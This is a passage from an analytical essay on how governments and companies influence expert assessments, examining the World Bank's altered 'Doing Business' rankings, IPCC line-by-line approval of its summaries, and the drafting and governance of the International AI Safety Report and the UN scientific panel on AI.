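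CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was more even in tone. CAISI described it as the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones, and found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English. Such a specific result is more useful to customers than a general warning about foreign AI, and it suggests that CAISI's staff were still reporting what they found.

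The larger distortion comes from which results the government publishes. It has published jailbreak rates for DeepSeek, but only officials and developers see the results of the classified tests on American models. There are ordinary reasons for this, since DeepSeek's models are public and the government receives the American ones under promises of confidentiality. Still, a reader who sees only the published results will think the problems are mainly in foreign models.

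### The "Doing Business" ranking

An investigator with full access to the World Bank's emails traced how a government's grade improved in the bank's "Doing Business" report. There is no such case yet in AI. The report ranked about 190 economies each year on how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rankings because they used them to attract investors.

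After the Bank's own review found irregularities in the data, its board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reported on two editions of the ranking in September 2021. The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had complained about their country's ranking, and the Bank was trying to persuade its member governments, including China, to increase its capital.

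WilmerHale found that aides to Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, had pressed the team to look for ways to raise China's score. It found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and Simeon Djankov, an adviser who had helped create the ranking, had also pressed the team to do this. Staff considered adding Hong Kong's results to China's, or counting only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's. In the end they changed China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. This raised the score by about one point out of 100, enough to return China to 78th.

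There may have been some argument for each change, because answers about a country's laws often need interpretation. But the staff looked for changes after seeing a rank their managers disliked, and they looked only at China's answers and only for changes that would help it. If they had reopened every country's doubtful answers by the same standard, some countries ranked near China would probably have gained too.

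The draft of the 2020 edition showed Jordan as the most improved country. WilmerHale found that Djankov had told the team to alter data so that Saudi Arabia would overtake it. The likely purpose was to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the Bank, including the advisory services it bought. The Bank's position was close to that of a rating agency with a valued customer, though the effect on the overall ranking was tiny, since the Bank's correction moved Saudi Arabia only from 62nd to 63rd. The same correction raised Azerbaijan from 34th to 28th, so not every irregularity had favored the country it affected.

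Georgieva, who by 2021 was head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the 2018 edition, said Georgieva had never pressured him to change the data. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the Bank, called WilmerHale's report a hatchet job. The IMF's board reviewed the matter, decided in October 2021 that the evidence did not conclusively show that Georgieva had acted improperly, and kept her in office.

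Those replies concern who was responsible. They don't undermine the finding that figures were altered, since the Bank had already identified and corrected the alterations before WilmerHale began its investigation. By WilmerHale's account, managers who needed China's goodwill chose the numbers, and it does not describe Chinese officials doing so.

The Bank ended "Doing Business" when it released the findings. Its replacement, "Business Ready", first appeared in October 2024. It scores countries on several separate measures and gives no overall rank, so finance ministers no longer have a single number to object to.

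## Line-by-line government approval at the IPCC

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, governments must agree on every sentence of a report's summary. This procedure, called line-by-line approval, gives them a formal right to change the text, which they exercise in front of one another. World Bank managers, by contrast, had the "Doing Business" figures altered in private. Many of the governments are also assessed parties, because the IPCC's reports describe whose emissions are rising and how well climate treaties have worked.

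### How the IPCC makes a report

Governments influence an IPCC report long before they approve it. They agree on its outline and, along with observer organisations, nominate experts. Each working group's bureau, an elected group of scientists, then chooses the authors, aiming for a mix of regions, views and experience. The authors assess published studies and do no new research. Experts comment on the first draft, and governments and experts comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment, and the team for the 2014 report on cutting emissions received more than 38,000.

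That report had 16 chapters and more than 1,000 pages, a technical summary of about 100 pages and a 33-page Summary for Policymakers. Under the IPCC (2013) rules, governments "accept" the chapters and technical summary as a whole, which means they consider this material comprehensive, objective and balanced. They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence, usually over about five days, with authors in the room.

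Delegates can ask to reword, add, move or delete anything in the summary. Authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) reports that authors judge whether each proposal fits the evidence, though delegates sometimes challenge that judgement.

The authors' veto protects readers from false statements better than from omissions. Suppose a draft sentence reads "Emissions rose by 20%, mainly because of coal." If the chapters support the claim about coal, the authors can stop a government from changing "coal" to "forestry". They have much less power to stop a government from deleting "mainly because of coal", because "Emissions rose by 20%" is still true.

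Governments decide by consensus. The rules let a country that still disagrees have its view recorded, so one objector does not have to block a sentence. But the session has to finish within days, and deleting a disputed passage is often the quickest way to do that.

### The 2014 summary on cutting emissions

Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary on cutting emissions, part of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records what happened to individual sentences. The table paraphrases four of them.

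| Subject | Draft | Objection | Approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of growth | Emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in any of the three decades before | China and Canada doubted this; Saudi Arabia and India wanted a longer period | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger absolute increases towards the end |
| Fossil fuels | Burning them caused 80% of the growth in 2000–2010 | Saudi Arabia wanted a longer period and no mention of fossil fuels | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industrial processes made up about 78% of the increase since 1970, and a similar share after 2000 |
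| Carbon dioxide since 1750 | More than half came in the last 40 years: about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes | China questioned the authors' high confidence | About half came in the last 40 years |
| Sectors | Energy supply and industry caused about 75% of the growth in 2000–2010 | Saudi Arabia wanted other sectors mentioned, including farming and forestry | Energy supply caused 47%, industry 30%, transport 11% and buildings 3% |

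The approved sentences are all defensible, and the one on sectors is more informative than the draft. The sentence on carbon dioxide since 1750 became milder than the figures support, as 1,100 out of 2,000 is 55%. Fossil fuels stayed in the text after an open argument in which Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility".

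The longest fight was over how to group countries. The draft used the World Bank's four income groups. One of its graphs showed emissions from upper-middle-income countries rising steeply between 2000 and 2010, according to the Center for American Progress. That group included China and Brazil. Emissions from high-income countries such as Germany had stagnated, according to RealClimate (2014), a blog run by climate scientists.

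The authors argued that income was the most important determinant of emissions they had assessed, and that the four groups put similar countries together. Many developing countries objected, including China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. Raman's *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting* gives their reasons from the perspective of the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' positions.

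Some of these reasons concerned method. The authors had put each country in one income group for the whole period from 1970 to 2010, although many had become much richer. Suppose two equally poor countries each emit 100 million tonnes in 1970. By 2010 one has industrialised and emits 300 million, while the other is still poor and emits 100 million. If the authors group the countries by their income in 2010, emissions triple in the middle-income group and stay flat in the low-income group. If they use income in 1970, both countries belong to one group, whose emissions double. Both descriptions are accurate, but grouping by 2010 income partly creates the difference between the groups, because countries that industrialise quickly end up in the richer one.

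Objectors also said that grouping countries by income didn't account for the emissions that rich countries had already produced. They wanted the usual division into developed and developing countries, or into regions. They pointed out that governments had removed income groups from another IPCC summary a month earlier.

Their political reason concerned the new climate treaty that governments planned to conclude in Paris in 2015. The existing UN convention put heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries. They suspected that graphs by income would help those countries argue that China or Brazil should do more. The suspicion was plausible, since Raman writes that some developed countries called the data the "weapon" they needed for the negotiations.

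The objection to the method justified a warning note or a second graph. Sweden suggested a footnote, and on the last day of talks the authors offered to drop the word "income" from the section except in a note on method. The objectors turned down both offers, which suggests the treaty mattered more to them than the statistics. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, then proposed deleting three graphs broken down by income and one by region, and the delegates agreed. They also cut the related text, including two whole paragraphs.

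One country suggested at least telling readers which chapters contained the deleted material. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed this as well, and the references were removed. Raman explains that agreeing to the references would have meant accepting the method. This argument is hard to defend, since a reference only shows readers where to find something. The IPCC (2014) record of the session also lists thirteen delegations, including Saudi Arabia and India but not China or Brazil, that recorded reservations about the income groups in the full report.

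The deleted graphs remained in the technical summary, and authors published them in the journal Science that July. Three articles there drew different lessons from the Berlin meeting. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi defended grouping countries by income, and National Geographic (2014) reports their finding that income growth was the factor most strongly correlated with emissions. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha thought the IPCC should face the political implications of how it presents data. According to Carbon Brief, they did not think government approval should be abolished.

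In the third article, Edenhofer and Jan Minx wrote that the authors' involvement had kept the summary consistent with the science. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, published by his research institute, PIK, Edenhofer said "the real challenge" was how facts and values become entangled. He did not think better procedures would solve the problem.

### Stavins's letter

The section on international cooperation lost even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter it was based on, wrote to the working group's co-chairs five days after the session and later made the letter public. Stavins reports in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (2014) that a small group of delegates got two hours, starting at 11 p.m. on the last night, to produce text that everyone would accept. The group deleted almost 75% of the draft. Objections from just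 one or two countries were enough to remove some examples and sentences.

Several delegates in that group, perhaps most, said they were negotiators in the UN climate talks. They were therefore approving an assessment of agreements that they or their colleagues had negotiated, which Stavins called "an irreconcilable conflict of interest". He blamed the procedure, not the delegates, who were doing their jobs.

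Government approval changed the summary's passage on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission targets for developed countries. RWL, a contributor to an email list on geoengineering, compared the draft with the approved version. The draft said that the protocol had had limited effects on global emissions because some countries had not ratified it, some had missed their commitments, and the targets covered only part of the world economy. The approved version says that the protocol "offers lessons" on participation, implementation and environmental effectiveness, but it doesn't state the lessons or mention the limited effects on emissions.

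The co-chairs replied in IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), acknowledging that the group had deleted text because governments were unlikely to approve it. They pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final version and that the substance of the full report was unaffected. The authors' agreement is good evidence that the remaining sentences are correct, but weak evidence that they are a fair selection, because authors who refused at one in the morning might have lost the whole section.

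Stavins stressed that his complaint concerned a single section. He wrote that the approval process had left the chapters and technical summary "completely untouched", which is slightly too strong, since the IPCC's record of the session mentions changes to the full report to make it consistent with the summary. Other authors disagreed about the summary as a whole. Victor said that governments had removed a strikingly large amount of science, while Yacob Mulugetta, who helped lead the energy chapter, called the result "fairly balanced" in Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*.

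Anyone who doubted the Berlin summary could look up what governments had removed, but few people read beyond a summary, and ministers and journalists mostly quote from it. Readers of METR's November report on Anthropic can't look up what was removed, because the company's redactions cover the evidence itself.

At the same meeting, the IPCC was also discussing conflicts of interest among its own elected leaders. Its expert advisers had found an inherent conflict in governments nominating those leaders. Its conflict-of-interest committee advised that leaders should not also sit in bodies that negotiate on the basis of IPCC findings. Some delegations rejected this conclusion, arguing that it would hurt developing countries, which have too few experts to fill the two roles with different people.

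### The 1995 edits to chapter 8

In an earlier dispute, critics accused an author of changing a chapter after scientists had finished reviewing it. The Second Assessment Report's summary on climate science said the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Governments approved the summary in Madrid in November 1995 after repeated objections from Saudi Arabia.

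Hughes describes an exchange there between Ben Santer, lead author of chapter 8, on human causes of climate change, and Mohammad Al Sabban, head of the Saudi delegation. Santer lost his temper because the Saudis had skipped the drafting group and then objected to its text. Al Sabban replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world". Saudi Arabia gave way when it faced being the only country named in a footnote of dissent. The threat worked because Saudi Arabia was alone. In Berlin, a footnote naming a dozen or more countries would not have embarrassed any of them much.

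After Madrid, Santer revised chapter 8. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in The Wall Street Journal in June 1996 that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He listed sentences missing from the published chapter, including one that said no study had yet attributed any of the observed change to human causes. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for fossil-fuel and other companies, made similar accusations.

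Santer and other authors answered that he had made the changes in response to review comments, some of them from governments, as the IPCC's procedures required. He had also removed a closing summary because no other chapter had one. The published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

Seitz was right that the text had changed after Madrid and lost some strong disclaimers. But he did not show that the changes misrepresented the evidence, and the IPCC's leaders supported Santer's account. Governments had contributed to the confusion. Before Madrid, the US State Department had asked the IPCC to keep the chapters open until after the session and have authors adjust them in light of the discussion. That request concerned timing and procedure and is not evidence that Washington dictated the findings.

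A written list of the edits, with a reason for each, would have answered much of the criticism. The IPCC now requires something similar. Once governments have accepted a chapter, authors may make only minor editorial changes and changes needed to match the approved summary, and they must identify the second kind in writing (IPCC, 2024). Adjusting a chapter to fit its summary sounds backwards, but authors can prevent abuse by refusing to put anything in the summary that the chapter doesn't support.

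### The comments leaked in 2021

In October 2021 the BBC and Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism team, reported on tens of thousands of leaked comments on a draft IPCC report on cutting emissions. Most were ordinary suggestions, but some governments had asked the authors to remove conclusions that threatened important industries. The IPCC published the finished report in April 2022, so readers can check whether the authors made these changes.

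| Request | Published report |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia: remove phrases about the need for urgent and accelerated action | The summary says that limiting warming to 1.5°C or 2°C involves rapid, deep and in most cases immediate cuts |
| Australia: delete a reference to the influence of fossil-fuel lobbyists | The chapters discuss corporate lobbying against climate policy, but the summary does not |
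| Brazil and Argentina: weaken or remove passages in favour of eating less meat | The chapters describe the benefits of eating less meat; the summary refers to "balanced, sustainable healthy diets" |

The Saudi request failed. The other two fit a pattern seen in Berlin, in which an awkward finding stays in the chapters but disappears from the summary or becomes vague there. This doesn't prove that these comments were the cause. Authors may have thought the points too minor for a short text, or other governments could have raised them during approval. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist who has contributed to several IPCC reports, told the BBC that authors were under no pressure to accept comments and would not act on lobbying that the science didn't support.

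The leak mostly revealed early what the public would have learned anyway. When the IPCC invited governments to comment, its letter said that the IPCC would publish their comments, with each country's name, after approving the report. A government that asks for a passage to be cut therefore knows that its voters will be able to read the request. No AI company has promised to publish the comments it makes on an assessor's draft.

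Publishing comments may not reveal every form of influence. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that a government can gain influence when report authors share its nationality, and they test this using comments on the 2022 summary. Authors might favour comments from their own government out of loyalty or because they understand them better, and it is hard to tell which from the published comments.

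During the approval session for the same report, Saudi Arabia made seven recorded proposals to add "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. The word limits a statement to fossil fuels whose carbon dioxide is not captured, which leaves room to keep using oil and gas. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53. Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make the summary harder to use, though small additions requested by many countries could have the same result.

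### How much approval changes the findings

Disputes attract attention because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to what approval normally does. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared early and final drafts of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments. Government review and approval usually made the text longer, by between 17% and 53%. The summaries shrank only where governments could not agree on something politically sensitive, as in Berlin.

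*How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries* (2016) examines every revision to one summary that the researchers knew well. It reports that most changes came before the approval session and mainly improved clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes during the session had more to do with policy relevance, a fuller range of examples and nuances in expert judgement.

This is good evidence that governments don't spend most of the week deleting science. It is weaker evidence on whether they make findings milder, because a summary can gain 20 helpful sentences and lose the one that matters most to a treaty. The researchers also had a stake in the process. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group on climate impacts for the 2014 assessment, and he called approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively*.

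Authors may also understate a risk before any government sees the draft. In a 2013 paper subtitled "Erring on the side of least drama?", Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared past predictions with later observations and concluded that climate scientists had tended to underestimate several important changes. In 2007, for example, the IPCC's main projections of sea-level rise left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists could not yet model them well. Brysse and colleagues attributed the tendency to scientific norms of restraint and scepticism, which make an alarming mistake more embarrassing than a cautious one.

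The IPCC has also made errors in the other direction. A chapter in the 2007 assessment wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, though that claim never appeared in an approved summary. But if Brysse and colleagues are right about the general tendency, governments aren't necessarily responsible for a mild sentence in a summary, and they may be softening text that authors had already written cautiously. Neither study measures how much milder approved summaries are than their drafts.

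Approval also has a drawback that comparing drafts would not reveal. Edenhofer, Kolstad and Stavins (2016) wrote that procedural inefficiency and limits on what the IPCC could cover had made the IPCC increasingly unattractive to the best climate economists. If such people stop volunteering, the chapters get worse as well as the summary.

### Whether governments own what they approve

The usual defence of line-by-line approval is that governments can't easily dismiss findings they have approved themselves. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, describe the resulting sense of ownership as an important part of the IPCC's perceived success. Mach told Carnegie Science that agreeing on every sentence builds ownership among researchers as well as governments.

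In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, so approval evidently did not bind them to support it. But at the 2021 conference in Glasgow, nearly 200 governments, including those four, accepted a text that repeated one of the report's main figures, a cut of about 45% in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. They might have accepted that figure even if they had not approved the summary, but they would then have had an easy excuse to reject it.

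Government ownership of the reports is also uneven. Hughes found that the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions in the approval sessions for the three main reports of the sixth assessment. Of the countries that sent anyone to the synthesis-report sessions she examined, on average 59% had a single delegate, and one person cannot follow several drafting groups at once. During approval, many smaller countries mostly consent to what others have negotiated.

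The defence is therefore strongest for findings about the physical climate, where governments have approved increasingly firm statements since 1995, and weakest for assessments of governments' own conduct. If governments will approve a sentence on the Kyoto Protocol only after its substance has been removed, their approval commits them to very little. The International AI Safety Report, which took the IPCC as a model, does not require governments to agree on its text.

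### The seventh assessment

The current assessment, the seventh, began in 2023, and governments have already fought over its contents. At a meeting in Hangzhou in early 2025, they approved outlines for the three main reports, which set out what authors must cover. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*, some delegations pushed to weaken or remove scientific language that governments had previously accepted. The outline on physical science largely kept its core concepts, but those on impacts and on cutting emissions lost key terms. The group campaigns for strong climate policy, so it had reason to worry about such changes. Authors can still discuss a subject that isn't named in an outline, but its inclusion is harder to defend if a government later says it doesn't belong.

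Governments also disagreed about the timetable. The European Union and many small island states wanted the reports in time for the UN's 2028 review of progress on the Paris Agreement. India, Saudi Arabia and others said that a faster schedule would leave too little time for research from developing countries and for their governments to review drafts. This is a reasonable concern for a country with one or two delegates, but with a later date, the 2028 review would take place without the new findings. A meeting in Lima in October 2025 ended without agreement.

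In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC. American scientists can still contribute if other organisations nominate them. But a government that leaves loses its say over the wording of the IPCC's summaries and can more easily disown them.

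## Drafting international reports on AI

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023 but have no vote on its text. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI, and governments don't approve its reports either. Authors on both projects avoid the late-night bargaining that removed the substance from the IPCC's passage on the Kyoto Protocol, but the public learns less about what changes governments and companies requested.

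### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed on the project at the Bletchley Park summit. The UK, which hosted the summit, asked Bengio to chair the project. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope, content and wording. Governments nominate an advisory panel, whose members comment on drafts. If the members can't agree, the chair decides. A member who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

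Those rules formally covered only the interim version of May 2024 and the first full edition of January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same process for the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the team then sent a combined draft to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations. The nominees gave only technical feedback.

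Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition: Advai, Anthropic, Cohere, Deloitte, Digital Umuganda, Domyn, G42, Google DeepMind, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, HumAIn, IBM, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Qhala. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had also reviewed the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition also lists about 30 civil society reviewers, though one of them, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry.

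The secretariat for the 2026 edition had nine people from UK AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. British officials can therefore see what every other government asked for, and their institute's own tests are part of the evidence. The chair has the final say, which limits what they could do with this position. The UK has agreed to provide the secretariat only until the project finds a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

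The table compares this process with the IPCC's procedure for its summaries.

| | IPCC summary | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who comments on drafts | Experts and governments | Specialists, government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society |
| Who settles the wording | Governments by consensus, though authors can refuse changes that contradict the chapters | The chair |
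| Whether the public can read the comments | Yes, with each country's name | The rules don't provide for it |
| How a government can dissent | It can have its view recorded | Its nominee can ask for a footnote or an appendix entry |
| What governments commit to | Every sentence | Nothing in the text |

A government without a vote can't block a sentence until the others give way, so it has to persuade the writers. But because it hasn't approved the findings, it can ignore them more easily. The UK government has tried to recover some of the commitment that formal approval would have brought by giving the nominees the job of promoting the findings in their own countries. Even formal approval didn't stop four governments from refusing to welcome the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, so governments may not be much less committed without it.

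### What "full discretion" means

Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. They explain on the same page that the writers considered reviewers' feedback and used it where appropriate. The writers could refuse any suggestion, but companies and governments could still have influenced the content through suggestions the writers accepted.

Suppose a company's reviewer points out that a draft quotes a test score from an outdated model, and the writers correct it. The reviewer also suggests changing "developers cannot reliably prevent this" to "developers face challenges in preventing this". If the writers agreed, the published sentence would be the same whether they did so because the evidence for the stronger wording was thin or because it was late in the process and the change seemed harmless.

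The writers have less reason than METR to please a company. They mostly synthesise published research, so they don't depend on access to models that a company could withdraw if it disliked a paragraph. But much of that research comes from the companies. Part of the 2026 edition's evidence that attackers, including state-linked groups, use AI in cyber operations comes from AI companies' security analyses. The edition also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company can affect findings like these by deciding what to publish, before it receives a draft to review.

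No public document shows that a company or government got the International AI Safety Report to soften a finding. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because the public record would be unlikely to reveal it. The 2024 rules call for an open process, subject to government confidentiality, but do not provide for publishing drafts, comments or the writers' replies. A footnote of dissent would reveal only a request that the writers had refused, since a nominee whose request was accepted would have no reason to dissent.

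Comparing editions is a poor substitute for comparing drafts, because the evidence also changes from one edition to the next. The clearest documented change is in scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2026 edition dropped to focus on "emerging risks", those arising from the most capable systems. In a foreword, Bengio wrote that careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's work.

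AI companies had reason to welcome the removal of these subjects, because they face lawsuits over copyright and complaints about their energy use. But the edition kept its chapters on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which are about as awkward for the companies. The change also fits Bengio's long-standing concern with catastrophic risks. He wrote that it followed "extensive consultation" but didn't name who had asked for it. Publishing the main submissions would let readers check whether companies had wanted the subjects removed.

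### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States was one of the 30 countries that nominated experts for the 2025 edition, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. The panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from 29 countries, not including the United States. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

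The Commerce Department, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond to a request for an explanation. A general US retreat from international bodies seems a more likely explanation than dislike of the findings. The United States had left the World Health Organization in January and announced its withdrawal from the IPCC. In the month the report came out, it also voted against the UN's AI panel, which had not yet written anything.

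There is no sign that the refusal changed the text. The chair, unlike the IPCC, could publish without any government's consent. The American comments remain unpublished, but the writers may have already accepted some of them in the hope of support. If so, they did not get that support.

The US government's refusal to back the report probably did more harm to its standing. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better", and most of the leading developers are under American jurisdiction. Five large American developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) reviewed the edition and are listed in its acknowledgements, but their government is not among its backers.

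### Negotiating the UN panel

Governments agreed in 2024 to create the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and spent much of 2025 arguing over its rules. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the main dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). According to Oweke, the bloc wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Countries agreed much more widely that it should be independent of large technology companies.

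The companies saw this differently. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, responded to the first draft in April by calling it essential that the panel include industry representatives, because so much of the expertise is in the private sector. It also asked for protection against "undue political interference". Companies do know things about AI that nobody else does, but a panel can question their experts without making them authors, and the final rules allow it to consult outsiders informally.

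The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council amend the panel's language if two-thirds of the council's members agreed, with dissenting opinions noted. The UN did not adopt the proposal. The rule would have stopped one or two objectors from removing a sentence as they did at the IPCC's Berlin session, but a large majority could still have removed one. If each of the UN's 193 members had held one seat on the council, the 134 developing countries would have had 69% of the votes, just enough to rewrite any sentence if they voted together.

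In mid-May, negotiators were considering a 20-member committee to appoint the panel, with governments nominating half its members and the UN Secretary-General appointing the rest (CADE, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). By June they had replaced it with a simpler plan in which the Secretary-General would propose 40 names to the General Assembly. The table compares four points across the General Assembly drafts of 4 June, 24 June and 17 July and the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August.

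| Version | Nominations by governments | Most members allowed | Conflicts of interest | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Secretary-General gives them due consideration | No limit | Candidates encouraged to disclose | No duty to publish |
| 24 June | Same | Two per nationality | Candidates must disclose | Public |
| 17 July | No mention | Two per affiliation | Candidates must disclose | Public |
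| 26 August | Secretary-General gives them due consideration | Two per nationality or affiliation | Candidates must disclose | Public |

Negotiators made disclosure compulsory within three weeks, which was an improvement. Governments also restored their nominations to the text at the last stage, so the developing countries recovered part of what they had wanted. Nobody can trace a sentence of the International AI Safety Report through its drafts in this way.

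The final text requires members to keep their disclosures up to date, but it still doesn't specify who may read them or what happens when a member has a conflict. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed working rules and settled for a vague resolution, which left the panel to write the rules itself.

### Choosing the 40 members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's AI panel in an open call in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and in February 2026 the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

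The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to any attempt to regulate a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, but its findings could strengthen the case of governments that want to regulate AI. The Inquirer reported that America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote the previous August, though it demanded a vote on an unrelated text the same day.

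Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a senior post at Sberbank, a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on a single list, Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without withholding its support from the other 39 people on it. But a single list also prevents governments from striking out scientists whose views they dislike.

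Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Even so, company staff have a more direct role on the panel than in the International AI Safety Report. Barral helps decide what the UN panel concludes, whereas a Google DeepMind reviewer of the report can only suggest changes to Bengio's writers.

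Four members can't outvote the other 36, and they may know better than anyone which of a developer's claims to doubt. The risk is greater in small working groups, where a draft on company safeguards might depend on two or three people. A rule against members working on passages about their employers would reduce this risk, and the group would lose little of their expertise because they could still answer the others' questions.

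### The preliminary report

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) was released on 1 July 2026, after the panel first met on 3 March. The panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report describes its content as a "broad consensus" and cautions that no member necessarily endorses every point. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts for later, and this first report had much less time for review than an IPCC report.

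UN staff supported the work, which raised the question of whether the panel was independent of the UN. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. The office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. The UN states that it does not direct the panel's science or review or approve its findings, and the three people who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content.

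The panel did reach one conclusion that suits its host, the UN. It called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous discussion between AI developers, governments and scientists. The idea is reasonable, since existing summits and forums each cover only some countries or subjects, and the panel presented the platform as an addition to them. But because its mandate is to avoid prescribing policy, the panel should explain carefully why it favours an arrangement that would give the UN more to do.

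A smaller example involves Sberbank, whose GigaChat the panel named among examples from several regions in a passage on openly released models. The report's references also include an article on the diagnostic accuracy of a health assistant built on GigaChat. This isn't evidence that Neznamov asked for the mention or the citation, and the same passage names Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. But readers can't rule out such a request, because the report doesn't include members' declarations or list who worked on which passages.

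Governments had their clearest effect on the report's content before the panel existed, when they agreed to a founding resolution that excludes military AI. The preliminary report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological risks that concern the military. Many of these governments have armed forces interested in military AI. The panel quoted the restriction and explained what it had omitted, so readers at least know what is missing and why.

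At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a much less enthusiastic response, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, in which they argued that the panel had not shown how it would protect its independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the panel.

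Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. The founding resolution requires the UN to make contributions public, and a list of names meets this requirement only minimally. The amounts matter because a gift that covers 5% of the budget creates much less dependence than one that covers 60%. They stressed that none of this was evidence that donors or companies had captured the panel. They also noted that the IPCC keeps its authors' declarations confidential but has a standing committee that reviews them.

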